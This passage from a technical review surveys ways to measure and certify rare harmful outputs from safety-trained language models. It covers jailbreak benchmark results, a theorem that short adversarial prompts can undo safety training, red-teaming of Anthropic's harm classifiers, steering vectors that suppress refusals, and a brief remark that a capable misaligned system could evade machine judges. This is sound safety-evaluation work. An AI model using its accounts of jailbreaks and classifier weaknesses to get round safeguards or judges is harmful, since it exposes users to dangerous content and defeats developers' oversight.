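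The uniform version is a better control because it uses RAD's algorithm without the tail weighting. It lost 25.1% of the HarmBench comparisons against the reference model, while the linear, power, exponential, VaR and CVaR versions lost between 11% and 14%. This is the best evidence for the claim, and it suggests that tail weighting helps within RAD. But Safe RLHF, which constrains only the mean, lost 11.5% against the same reference model. So tail weighting may have fixed a weakness of uniform RAD without making the model more robust than Safe RLHF.

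Chittepu and colleagues don't report which HarmBench prompts they used, or how many. They describe the prompts only as adversarially constructed. HarmBench is also a framework for automated attacks, so the prompts could have been plain harmful requests or the output of an attack. Without the number of prompts, readers can't work out how much of the variation comes from the choice of prompts.

As in the HC-RLHF comparison, pairwise verdicts don't give the number of harmful answers, so they can't show whether a tail limit held on the new prompts.

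### CS-RLHF on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports results on 120 jailbreak prompts from its own test set. Its CS-RLHF model answered 106 of them safely, and Safe RLHF answered 22 safely.

The judge was the cost model used to train CS-RLHF, and its training data included jailbreak prompts from the same collection. CS-RLHF had therefore been trained to satisfy this judge, while Safe RLHF had been trained against a different one. In the audit described earlier, the judge also failed to flag at least 35% of the CS-RLHF answers that humans considered unsafe. If it missed 35% here too, and all 14 of its flags were correct, about 22 of the 120 answers were harmful.

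In a further experiment, the team set the penalty on cost to 30, instead of the 20 listed among its main settings. The cost model used in training then scored every answer as safe, including every answer to a jailbreak prompt, but many answers became less helpful. A high score from this model therefore proves little, because a developer can get a perfect one by raising the penalty, whether or not humans would agree that the answers are safe.

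Human judgements on JailbreakBench, the public benchmark, are stronger evidence. Of 200 answers, evaluators judged 17 from CS-RLHF unsafe, compared with 86 from Safe RLHF. The team also trained two hybrid models to separate the effect of its cost model from that of its fixed penalty. People judged all four models on JailbreakBench and on prompts from the team's own dataset.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, team's own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
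|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The full CS-RLHF model loses only about two points on JailbreakBench, an outside benchmark, so its advantage isn't confined to the team's own prompts. But the benchmark isn't fully independent of the team's dataset, because the team wrote 200 of the dataset's prompts to follow a similar design. The cost model may well have trained on prompts much like the ones in the test.

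These gains also aren't evidence for tail constraints in particular, because both training objectives limit the *mean* learned cost. They came from a different cost model and a fixed penalty, which together added 34.5 points on JailbreakBench, more than the sum of their separate gains.

CS-RLHF failed at least once in each of the benchmark's ten categories, which range from fraud to physical harm. In economic harm, it failed as often as Safe RLHF, on 2 of 20 prompts. Overall, it failed on 17 of 200 prompts, which would put its true failure rate between about 5% and 13% if the prompts were a random sample of what attackers send. Someone chose the prompts, however, so that interval doesn't apply to attackers in general.

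In a larger comparison, people read pairs of answers to 1,172 test prompts, some of them jailbreaks. They judged CS-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677 prompts and more harmful on 455, with 40 ties. Against SACPO, the stepwise method from Wachi and colleagues, CS-RLHF won 554 comparisons on harmlessness and lost 509, a gap small enough to be chance. The paper's abstract gives a preference rate of about 60% for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the rates were 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness against Safe RLHF, and 60% and 52% against SACPO.

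Another comparison tested CS-RLHF and several commercial models on 40 jailbreak prompts. CS-RLHF gave unsafe answers to 15% of the prompts and, according to the paper, twice as many safe answers as GPT-5. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 is easier to jailbreak. If the team applied its usual labelling rule, a model would score badly for answering novelists and students in detail.

The team warns that "as jail-breaking prompts evolve, our models may not be safe" and acknowledges that 2,500 training examples can't cover every kind of unsafe prompt. It leaves attacks through images or audio, and attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, to later work.

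### Why lowering the probability of harm may not stop an attacker

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers who adapt to a defence typically find new ways past it. A possible explanation is a theorem that Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* about models whose safety training makes bad behaviour unlikely without removing it.

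They score every sentence for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and write the language model as a mixture of two parts:

$$\mathbb{P}=\eta\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

$\mathbb{P}_-$ behaves badly, $\mathbb{P}_+$ behaves well, and $\eta$ is the weight of the bad part before the model has read any prompt. A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad part after a prompt $s$ are

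$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\times\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

Text that is more typical of the bad part raises these odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence of such text adds, on average, more than some amount $b$ to the logarithm of the odds, however long the text already is. They also assume that the bad part stays bad after every possible prompt, with an expected score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number. (The paper uses $\alpha$ for the weight and $\beta$ for the evidence per sentence.)

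Under these assumptions, for any $\epsilon>0$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length of

$$\frac{1}{b}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\eta}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\Big)\ \text{sentences}$$

The formula depends on the initial weight only through its logarithm. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\eta)$ is between 18 and 30 and $b$ is between 5 and 20. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 1 to 7 sentences, even though the bad part's initial weight is less than one in 60 million.

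Making the bad part a thousand times less likely, by lowering its weight $\eta$, adds $\log(1000)/b$ to the length of the prompt an attacker needs, or between 0.35 and 1.4 sentences. The weight $\eta$ isn't the same as the share of harmful answers on $D$, but training that merely makes harmful text less likely would tend to lower both. With such training, a developer could tighten a chance constraint from 1% to 0.001%, which would greatly help ordinary users, but an attacker would need perhaps one more sentence.

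If the system samples $n$ answers and returns the best-behaved one, the required length grows by only $\log(n)/b$, even if the selection uses the true behaviour scores. With ten answers, the increase is less than half a sentence. It is so small because ten attempts make a good answer at most ten times as likely, which helps little once a prompt has made one very unlikely. Selection can still work well on ordinary test prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that when the CS-RLHF model generated ten answers to each of 80 prompts and the scoring formula picked one, an expert judged 76 of the 80 picks safe.

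A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, helps more. Under some further assumptions, the prompt length that guarantees a successful attack then grows in proportion to the length of that instruction. In a conversation, it also grows with the amount of text the model has written, because well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good part.

### How far the theorem applies

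The theorem applies only if part of the model always behaves badly, so a small probability of bad behaviour is not enough. For example, suppose a model makes each sentence harmful with probability one in a million, whatever the prompt. No prompt can make this model worse, and no part of it always behaves badly. Such a part would write $n$ harmful sentences in a row with certainty, whereas the whole model does so with probability $10^{-6n}$. The weight of that part could therefore be at most $10^{-6n}$ for every $n$, so it would have to be zero.

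Real language models depend on their prompts far more than this one does, and they have plausibly learned to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them malicious. Nobody has established whether safety training leaves a part that stays bad after *every* prompt. Training could also change how the model continues unusual text, so that adding more malicious text to the prompt eventually stops being evidence for the bad part.

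The experiments give the theory some support. Wolf and colleagues worked with Llama 2 13B chat and used separately tuned models as stand-ins for the bad part, because a real model has no natural way to be split into its parts. The chat model lost its trained behaviour after roughly three sentences, close to the length calculated from the fitted parameters. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. But the experiments tested only agreeableness and opinions about immigration. They didn't test whether a model can be made to give detailed and correct instructions for something dangerous, which is a different task from expressing an attitude.

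The paper also suggests that RLHF may make some attacks easier. Its estimate of $b$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same kind of model before safety training. If RLHF lowers the weight of the bad part but makes it stand out more from the good one, the two effects on prompt length could cancel out. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is thin because it comes from only two behaviours, measured with proxies.

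Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only a model with fixed weights that has to answer. It does not cover a separate classifier that can block the answer, though some developers now rely on such classifiers against the most dangerous requests.

### Harm classifiers under attack

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its first system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They block a prompt or an answer if its score is too high, so if a harmful answer gets through, the classifiers have failed to detect it.

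Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested successive versions of the system by paying people to attack them (red-teaming). The attackers had to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A grading model compared each answer with a list of topics that a complete answer would cover. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many of these topics as an answer from a model without safeguards. If one strategy succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, the researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability.

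| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of the 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap first classifier followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer designs appear to have about half as many vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least as favourable to the newer system as 13 to 2 would occur about one time in four. Combining the two newer designs gives 7 vulnerabilities against 13, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, but an attacker who is close to success sends many similar ones. The tests also differed in other ways, since the rebuilt 2025 design protected a different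 Claude model and the researchers changed the questions and payments for the two-stage system.

The final version adds a classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, which the model has to compute anyway. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on this version got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The table uses a lower threshold, under which an attack that got half the detail on six questions would still be a high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues report that this version was the most robust of their systems, measured by the rate at which vulnerabilities were discovered and the minimum time to discover one.

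The newer system also interferes less with ordinary use. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the original 2025 system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. When they ran the new system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those flags may have been correct, so it would probably block an even smaller share of harmless exchanges.

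The new system used less than one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier in the second row of the table, which itself used about 50% more than the rebuilt 2025 design. If that rebuilt design had the same 23% overhead as the original, the new system's overhead would be a little under 1%. Low overhead also matters for safety, because it makes a developer more likely to keep a classifier running on all traffic.

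### What red-teaming can establish

These tests have an advantage over the bounds in earlier sections because they need no assumption about the distribution of prompts. The attackers choose their prompts after the system is finished, as they would in practice. If the grader is right, a successful attack proves that the system can give a harmful answer.

Failing to find a successful attack is harder to interpret. If successful attacks arrived at a constant rate per hour of work, 1,700 hours without one would put the rate below about one per 570 hours, with 95% confidence. For comparison, attackers found four strategies that got the rebuilt 2025 design to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours by their own reports. The comparison favours the new system because it was held to a laxer standard, but it suggests that an attack now takes considerably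 more work.

The rate of 8.8 vulnerabilities per million queries is a bound on the effort of discovering a working attack, and it applies only to people with similar skills, tools and incentives to those tested. The rate could also rise as attackers learn from each other. It can't be converted into a probability that a user receives a harmful answer, because once someone has found a working attack, the same strategy works on most of the questions and others can copy it.

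All eight questions also concerned weapons of mass destruction. A classifier trained for that topic may have no effect on responses about fraud or self-harm, which the cost models in Safe RLHF were meant to cover.

The two-stage system's test results depended heavily on who attacked it. No participant in the paid program found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain, but they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

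## Rebuilding the bound on human labels

Red-teaming can prove that a system sometimes fails, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get harmful answers. To bound that rate, people have to judge the model's answers to a random sample of real prompts. The methods described so far mostly limit the learned score, so the score's errors carry over into the guarantee. Conformal tail risk control, from Chen and colleagues, uses the learned score only to choose which responses to discard, and uses human ratings of the remaining responses to determine whether the limit holds.

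### Conformal tail risk control

The method starts from a finished language model and doesn't retrain it.

1. Draw $n$ prompts from the population that the model will serve, and sample a set of candidate responses to each. People rate every candidate for harm, and a refusal counts as 0.
2. Pick a cutoff $\lambda$ and keep the candidates whose machine score is below it.
3. For each prompt, record the worst human rating among the candidates that remain. If none remains, the model declines to answer and the rating is 0.
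4. Calculate the CVaR of these $n$ worst ratings and add a margin for sampling error:

$$U(\lambda)=\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta(\lambda)+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\lambda)}{\sqrt n}$$

5. Repeat for other cutoffs, and choose the loosest one for which $U$ is at most $\tau$ there and at every stricter cutoff.

$z_{1-\delta}$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for $\delta=0.05$). $\hat\sigma$ is $s/(1-\beta)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings after every rating below the $\beta$-quantile is replaced with that quantile.

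For example, suppose people rate each response 0 or 1, and a developer with 1,000 prompts wants the CVaR at level 0.9 to be at most 0.25. At one cutoff, 20 prompts still have a harmful candidate. The estimated CVaR is 0.02/0.1 = 0.20 and the margin is 0.07, so the upper limit is 0.27 and the cutoff fails. A slightly stricter cutoff leaves 18 such prompts and passes, because its upper limit is just under 0.25.

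The procedure can test many cutoffs without the usual increase in the risk that one passes by luck. A looser cutoff keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, so the true CVaR can only rise as the cutoff loosens. The procedure can go past the cutoff where the true CVaR is exactly $\tau$ only if $U$ is too low at that point, which happens with probability at most about $\delta$.

### What a bad machine score costs

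Chen and colleagues' theorem holds however wrong the machine scores are, because they never enter the CVaR calculation. The cost model from the earlier example, which scored every response 0 and missed the 2% that were harmful, would have met any limit set on its own scores. Under conformal control, people would find the harmful responses among the candidates, and the CVaR at level 0.95 would be at least 0.4. If the limit were 0.1, the only acceptable cutoff would reject everything, so the guarantee would hold but the model would refuse every request.

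A more useful score reduces the number of samples the system needs to find a response that passes the cutoff. If a share $p$ of the responses to a prompt passes, the system needs $1/p$ samples on average. A score that ranks harm poorly needs a strict cutoff to remove the harmful responses, but that cutoff also removes many harmless ones and makes $p$ small.

Chen and colleagues suggest saving compute by sampling responses one at a time and returning the first that passes. Their proof doesn't fully cover this. Suppose only one in 1,000 responses to some prompt passes, and those that pass are always harmful. A calibration set of 40 candidates contains no passing response 96% of the time, so the prompt usually gets a rating of 0. But a system that keeps sampling until a response passes will always return a harmful one. The developer can fix this by applying the same filters as in calibration,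 drawing at most as many samples, and declining to answer if none passes.

Using the worst rating for each prompt makes the bound cautious. If each accepted response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 32 contains a harmful one 28% of the time, but a user who receives one at random would get a harmful one only 1% of the time. The bound holds however the system chooses among the accepted responses, because the worst human rating already accounts for any response it could pick. This includes choosing the response with the highest helpfulness reward, which raised the share of harmful answers from 0.55% to 67% in the earlier best-of-$n$ example.

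### The experiment with a stand-in for people

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings. They generated 40 responses to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and kept at most 32 after filtering for quality and variety. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to check it, with CVaR levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and limits between 0.15 and 0.35.

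The researchers used scores from the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human ratings of these responses. The machine scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on biased samples, which had rank correlations with the original of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. The average CVaR on the held-out prompts stayed within the limit in all reported settings. The number of samples needed per answer fell as the correlation rose, as expected.

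The experiment is a good check of the statistics, but it is less informative about human judgement. A classifier and its retrained copy probably disagree in simpler ways than a classifier and a group of people, and the stand-in for human raters always gives the same response the same label. The experiment also leaves out the work of labelling, which could require up to 192,000 ratings from real raters for the 6,000 calibration prompts. The published curves are averages over repeated random splits (15 for the main version), so they don't show how often a single split exceeded its limit.

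The theorem for the main version is asymptotic, so it holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely many prompts, although the paper's introduction describes the guarantees as finite-sample. The theorem also assumes that the worst ratings have a continuous distribution, but many of them are exactly 0 because of refusals. Neither problem is likely to matter much at level 0.9, where 600 of 6,000 prompts fall in the tail. At level 0.999 only six would, and a normal approximation would be hard to trust.

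Chen and colleagues also give two versions that are valid for any sample size. One uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution can be from the true one at any point. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, that limit is 1.75 percentage points, so the method must treat the top 1.75% of cases as having the worst possible rating. At level 0.99 the tail is only the top 1%, so the bound equals the worst possible rating and gives no information. Getting a lower bound than that would take more than about 18,400 prompts. The other version uses the Berk-Jones statistic and is tighter in the tail, but in the experiments it was more conservative than the asymptotic version and needed more samples per answer.

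All three versions cover only new prompts from the same population as the calibration prompts. The ratings also apply to only one model, so a developer would need new ratings after training the model further.

### Choosing a system prompt

A developer can use the same kind of bound to choose the system prompt, the standing instruction that a chatbot receives before the user's message. In the method from *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023), the developer tests a list of candidate system prompts on the same validation questions and calculates an upper confidence limit on a chosen measure of loss for each. The measure can be the mean, value at risk, CVaR or the inequality of losses between users. The developer discards the prompts whose limit is above the threshold and picks the most helpful of the rest.

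Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for a chatbot, Flan-T5-XXL, on 3,500 questions. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit on held-out questions, while the most helpful prompt that passed the test met it. Both prompts included an instruction to be a helpful chatbot. The first added instructions to give accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. Neither mentioned harmful requests, so their wording gave a developer little reason to expect one to be safer.

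Detoxify supplied the toxicity scores here too, so the certificate bounds a learned score. The mathematics would work equally well with human ratings. Unlike conformal control, Prompt Risk Control has no filter to tighten, so it returns nothing if none of the candidate system prompts is safe enough.

### Reweighting for a known change in prompts

Suppose a developer has rated responses to one set of prompts but expects a different mix of prompts in use. A CVaR limit covers every reweighting up to a cap, which makes it stricter than necessary if the developer already has examples of the new mix. Zollo and colleagues give a method for this case that needs only the text of the new prompts, not ratings.

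The method trains a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and uses its output to estimate the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{probability of }x\text{ in the new mix}}{\text{probability of }x\text{ in the old mix}}$$

It then keeps each rated example with probability $w(x)/b$, where $b$ is at least the largest weight. The remaining examples follow roughly the new mix, and the usual bounds apply to them after a correction for uncertainty in the weights. An average of $n/b$ examples remain, so if some type of prompt is 20 times as common in the new mix, a set of 40,000 ratings shrinks to 2,000 or fewer on average.

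Zollo and colleagues tested this under a large distribution shift. They had 40,000 scored examples of ordinary conversations and about 39,000 unscored prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They wanted to bound the median toxicity score on the second set.

| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Observed on held-out red-team prompts | 0.00083 |
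| Bound with reweighting | 0.01541 |

The uncorrected bound failed by a small margin. The corrected bound held, but it was 19 times the observed value. The median also doesn't measure how bad the worst answers are, and a tail bound would have to use far fewer of the reweighted examples.

Like a CVaR limit, reweighting gives no protection on prompts that the old data could never contain, because no rated example exists whose weight could be increased. A classifier trained on finite samples may still assign such prompts a moderate weight, and the procedure would then return a bound with no evidence behind it. Zollo and colleagues, whose red-team set represents the attacks that its writers thought of, recognise this difficulty with attackers and argue that a prompt distribution that developers could easily anticipate wouldn't be truly adversarial.

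### Correcting an imperfect judge

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have people label a small sample, a model label a large one, and use the small sample to correct the large one. The classic correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, needs two properties of the judge. Let $s$ be the share of harmful responses that it flags and $f$ the share of harmless ones. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share $f+(s-f)\theta$ of all responses, and solving for $\theta$ gives

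$$\theta=\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{s-f}$$

In the earlier example, the retrained CS-RLHF cost model would flag 5.7% of a language model's responses when only 1% were harmful. With the cost model's error rates ($s=98.5\%$ and $f=4.7\%$), the formula recovers the 1%.

However, $s$ and $f$ are themselves estimates. The 4.7% comes from 466 harmless responses, so it is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. This uncertainty carries over to the corrected harm rate, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 3%, even if the judge labels a billion responses.

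Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build a certification test that takes this into account. To certify a harm rate below $\alpha$, the share that the judge flags must be lower than

$$\alpha'-z\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2f(1-f)}{n_0}},\qquad \alpha'=f+(s-f)\alpha$$

where $n_J$ is the number of responses the judge labels, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses that people labelled. The three terms under the root represent the uncertainty in the flagged share, in $s$ and in $f$. In the example, with 10,000 judged responses and 95% confidence, the language model passes at $\alpha=5\%$, where its uncorrected score of 5.7% would have failed. It still doesn't pass at 2%. If people had instead labelled 1,000 random responses and found ten harmful ones, that alone would have supported a limit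 of 1.7%.

A judge doesn't always help. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when the corrected estimate has less random error than the same number of human labels used directly. If harm is rare and the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, the condition reduces to the judge's error rate being below the harm rate. At a harm rate of 1%, the judge must be right more than 99% of the time, and at one in 1,000, more than 99.9%. None of the cost models in the earlier audits comes close to 99.9%. Seven current judges also failed to meet the condition on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chatbots, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

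Prediction-powered inference instead takes the judge's average on the large sample and adds the average difference between human and machine labels on the small one. This generally gives a more powerful test than Feng and colleagues' method, as they found with Alpaca-7B responses on the Safe RLHF data. But the basic version also works poorly when harm is rare, because it estimates the rate of disagreement from the small sample, and in the example that rate is nearly five times the harm rate.

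Prediction-powered inference also requires the two samples to have the same share of harmful responses. Developers often add extra harmful cases to the human-labelled sample to learn how the judge fails. If half of that sample is harmful, the method estimates a harm rate of 4% in the example, four times the true rate. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula avoids this bias if the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless responses are each the same in both samples.

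But safety training can change those error rates, as earlier sections showed. If the judge then catches only half of the remaining harm, the formula gives 0.5% when the true rate is 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the calibration and test responses can introduce bias that the paper's diagnostics would not detect. A safe estimate therefore requires human labels on fresh responses from the current model to the kinds of prompts it will receive.

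Feng and colleagues caution that their normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare. Both methods also treat the human labels as the truth, which is a strong assumption when annotators disagree as often as they did in Safe RLHF.

### How many labels rare harm requires

If people judge $n$ independent responses and find none harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate $p$ solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives about $3/n$ when $p$ is small.

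| Limit to certify | Labels needed, with no harm found |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

At one minute per label, labeling the responses in the last row takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. If one response is harmful, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million labels. The model must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of harmful responses is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of producing none in three million responses.

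Limits this strict matter at the scale of popular chatbots. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a system answering a million queries a day with a harm rate of one in a million still produces about one harmful output a day.

### Making rare responses common

Angell and his co-authors began by repeatedly asking five safety-trained models the same 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They counted the questions that drew at least one harmful response.

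| Model | One response (most likely token at each step) | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one response per question would have rated the second and third models equally safe and missed nearly all the risk in both. But a language model fine-tuned as a judge labeled the responses as harmful or harmless, and repeated sampling also makes at least one false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless responses about 63% of the time. Some of the increase in the table may therefore come from the judge's errors.

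To avoid drawing 10,000 samples per question, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that steers it away from refusing. They sample from this version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

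Here $\pi$ is the original model, $q$ is the unsafe model, and $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the unsafe model does so half the time. Among 500 samples from the unsafe model, about 250 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is about 0.0001. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there is a 95% chance that they would contain no harmful responses.

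The estimate is correct on average, but it can be unstable when the two models differ a lot, because a few responses then get very large weights. The researchers reduce this risk by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the questions. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

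That comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 happens about once in 10,000 samples, so the reference value is very uncertain, and the researchers left out questions for which it was zero. They also report one probability of five in a trillion, which is too small to check by ordinary sampling. If the steered model rarely writes some type of harmful response that the original model does, most runs will miss it and underestimate the risk.

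The method also needs access to the model's weights, and every estimate depends on the judge. The StrongREJECT judge supplied $h$ for harmful requests, while gpt-oss-120b scored sycophancy and hallucination in a second set of tests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could evade them. In principle, people could provide $h$ instead. They could realistically label 500 responses to one question but not 10,000, so importance sampling could save human effort as well as computing. Labelling 500 responses to each of the 313 questions would still take about 156,000 labels.

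### From one question to many

An accurate estimate for one question may be far off for another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one of the new wordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who had tested only the original would have underestimated the risk from the new wording by a factor of about 200,000.

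Estimates for many questions can be combined into a prediction for new ones. If a share $F(\tau)$ of questions has a harm probability of at most $\tau$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ new questions has a harm probability above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues checked this by using 30% of their rewritten questions to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the test was fairly easy because they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every question in the 70% had a differently worded version in the 30%.

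This formula can't predict risks higher than any in the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict them by extrapolating. It estimates the probability that each test query produces a certain behaviour and studies how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold such that only one query in $n$ has a higher probability. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, $-\log Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$. The paper fits this curve to the ten riskiest test queries and extends it to larger $n$.

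For example, if $Q$ is one in a million at 100 queries and one in 10,000 at 1,000 queries, then $-\log Q$ has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, $Q$ reaches about 0.2% at 10,000 queries and 1.7% at 100,000. A test that sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would probably have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues made such forecasts for requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution. These forecasts are useful for planning, but they are too low too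 often to serve as an upper limit at 95% confidence, which should be too low in at most 5% of cases.

To save computing, the researchers based most of these forecasts on the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, or of a key word in it, instead of measuring harm directly. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the probability of one sentence can greatly understate the risk. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole responses and searched them for the key word, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. Importance sampling with a judge or with people would come closer to measuring harm. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later ones come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

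*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare prompts instead of rare responses. It defines an artificial distribution of prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, then works towards extreme behaviour in stages. The first stage keeps the tenth of prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour. The second generates similar prompts that are at least as extreme and again keeps the top tenth, which reaches behaviour with a probability of one in 100 under the original distribution. Further stages reach rarer behaviour, and some estimates needed only 200 evaluations.

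Eshra and colleagues applied this to excessively long and repetitive answers, which a program can measure without a judge. For harm, a judge or a person would have to score the answers at every stage. A machine judge's errors would then affect which prompts the search keeps, because prompts whose harmful answers it missed would drop out at the first stage. Eshra and colleagues also found that their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and they advise against treating them as the rates real users would experience.
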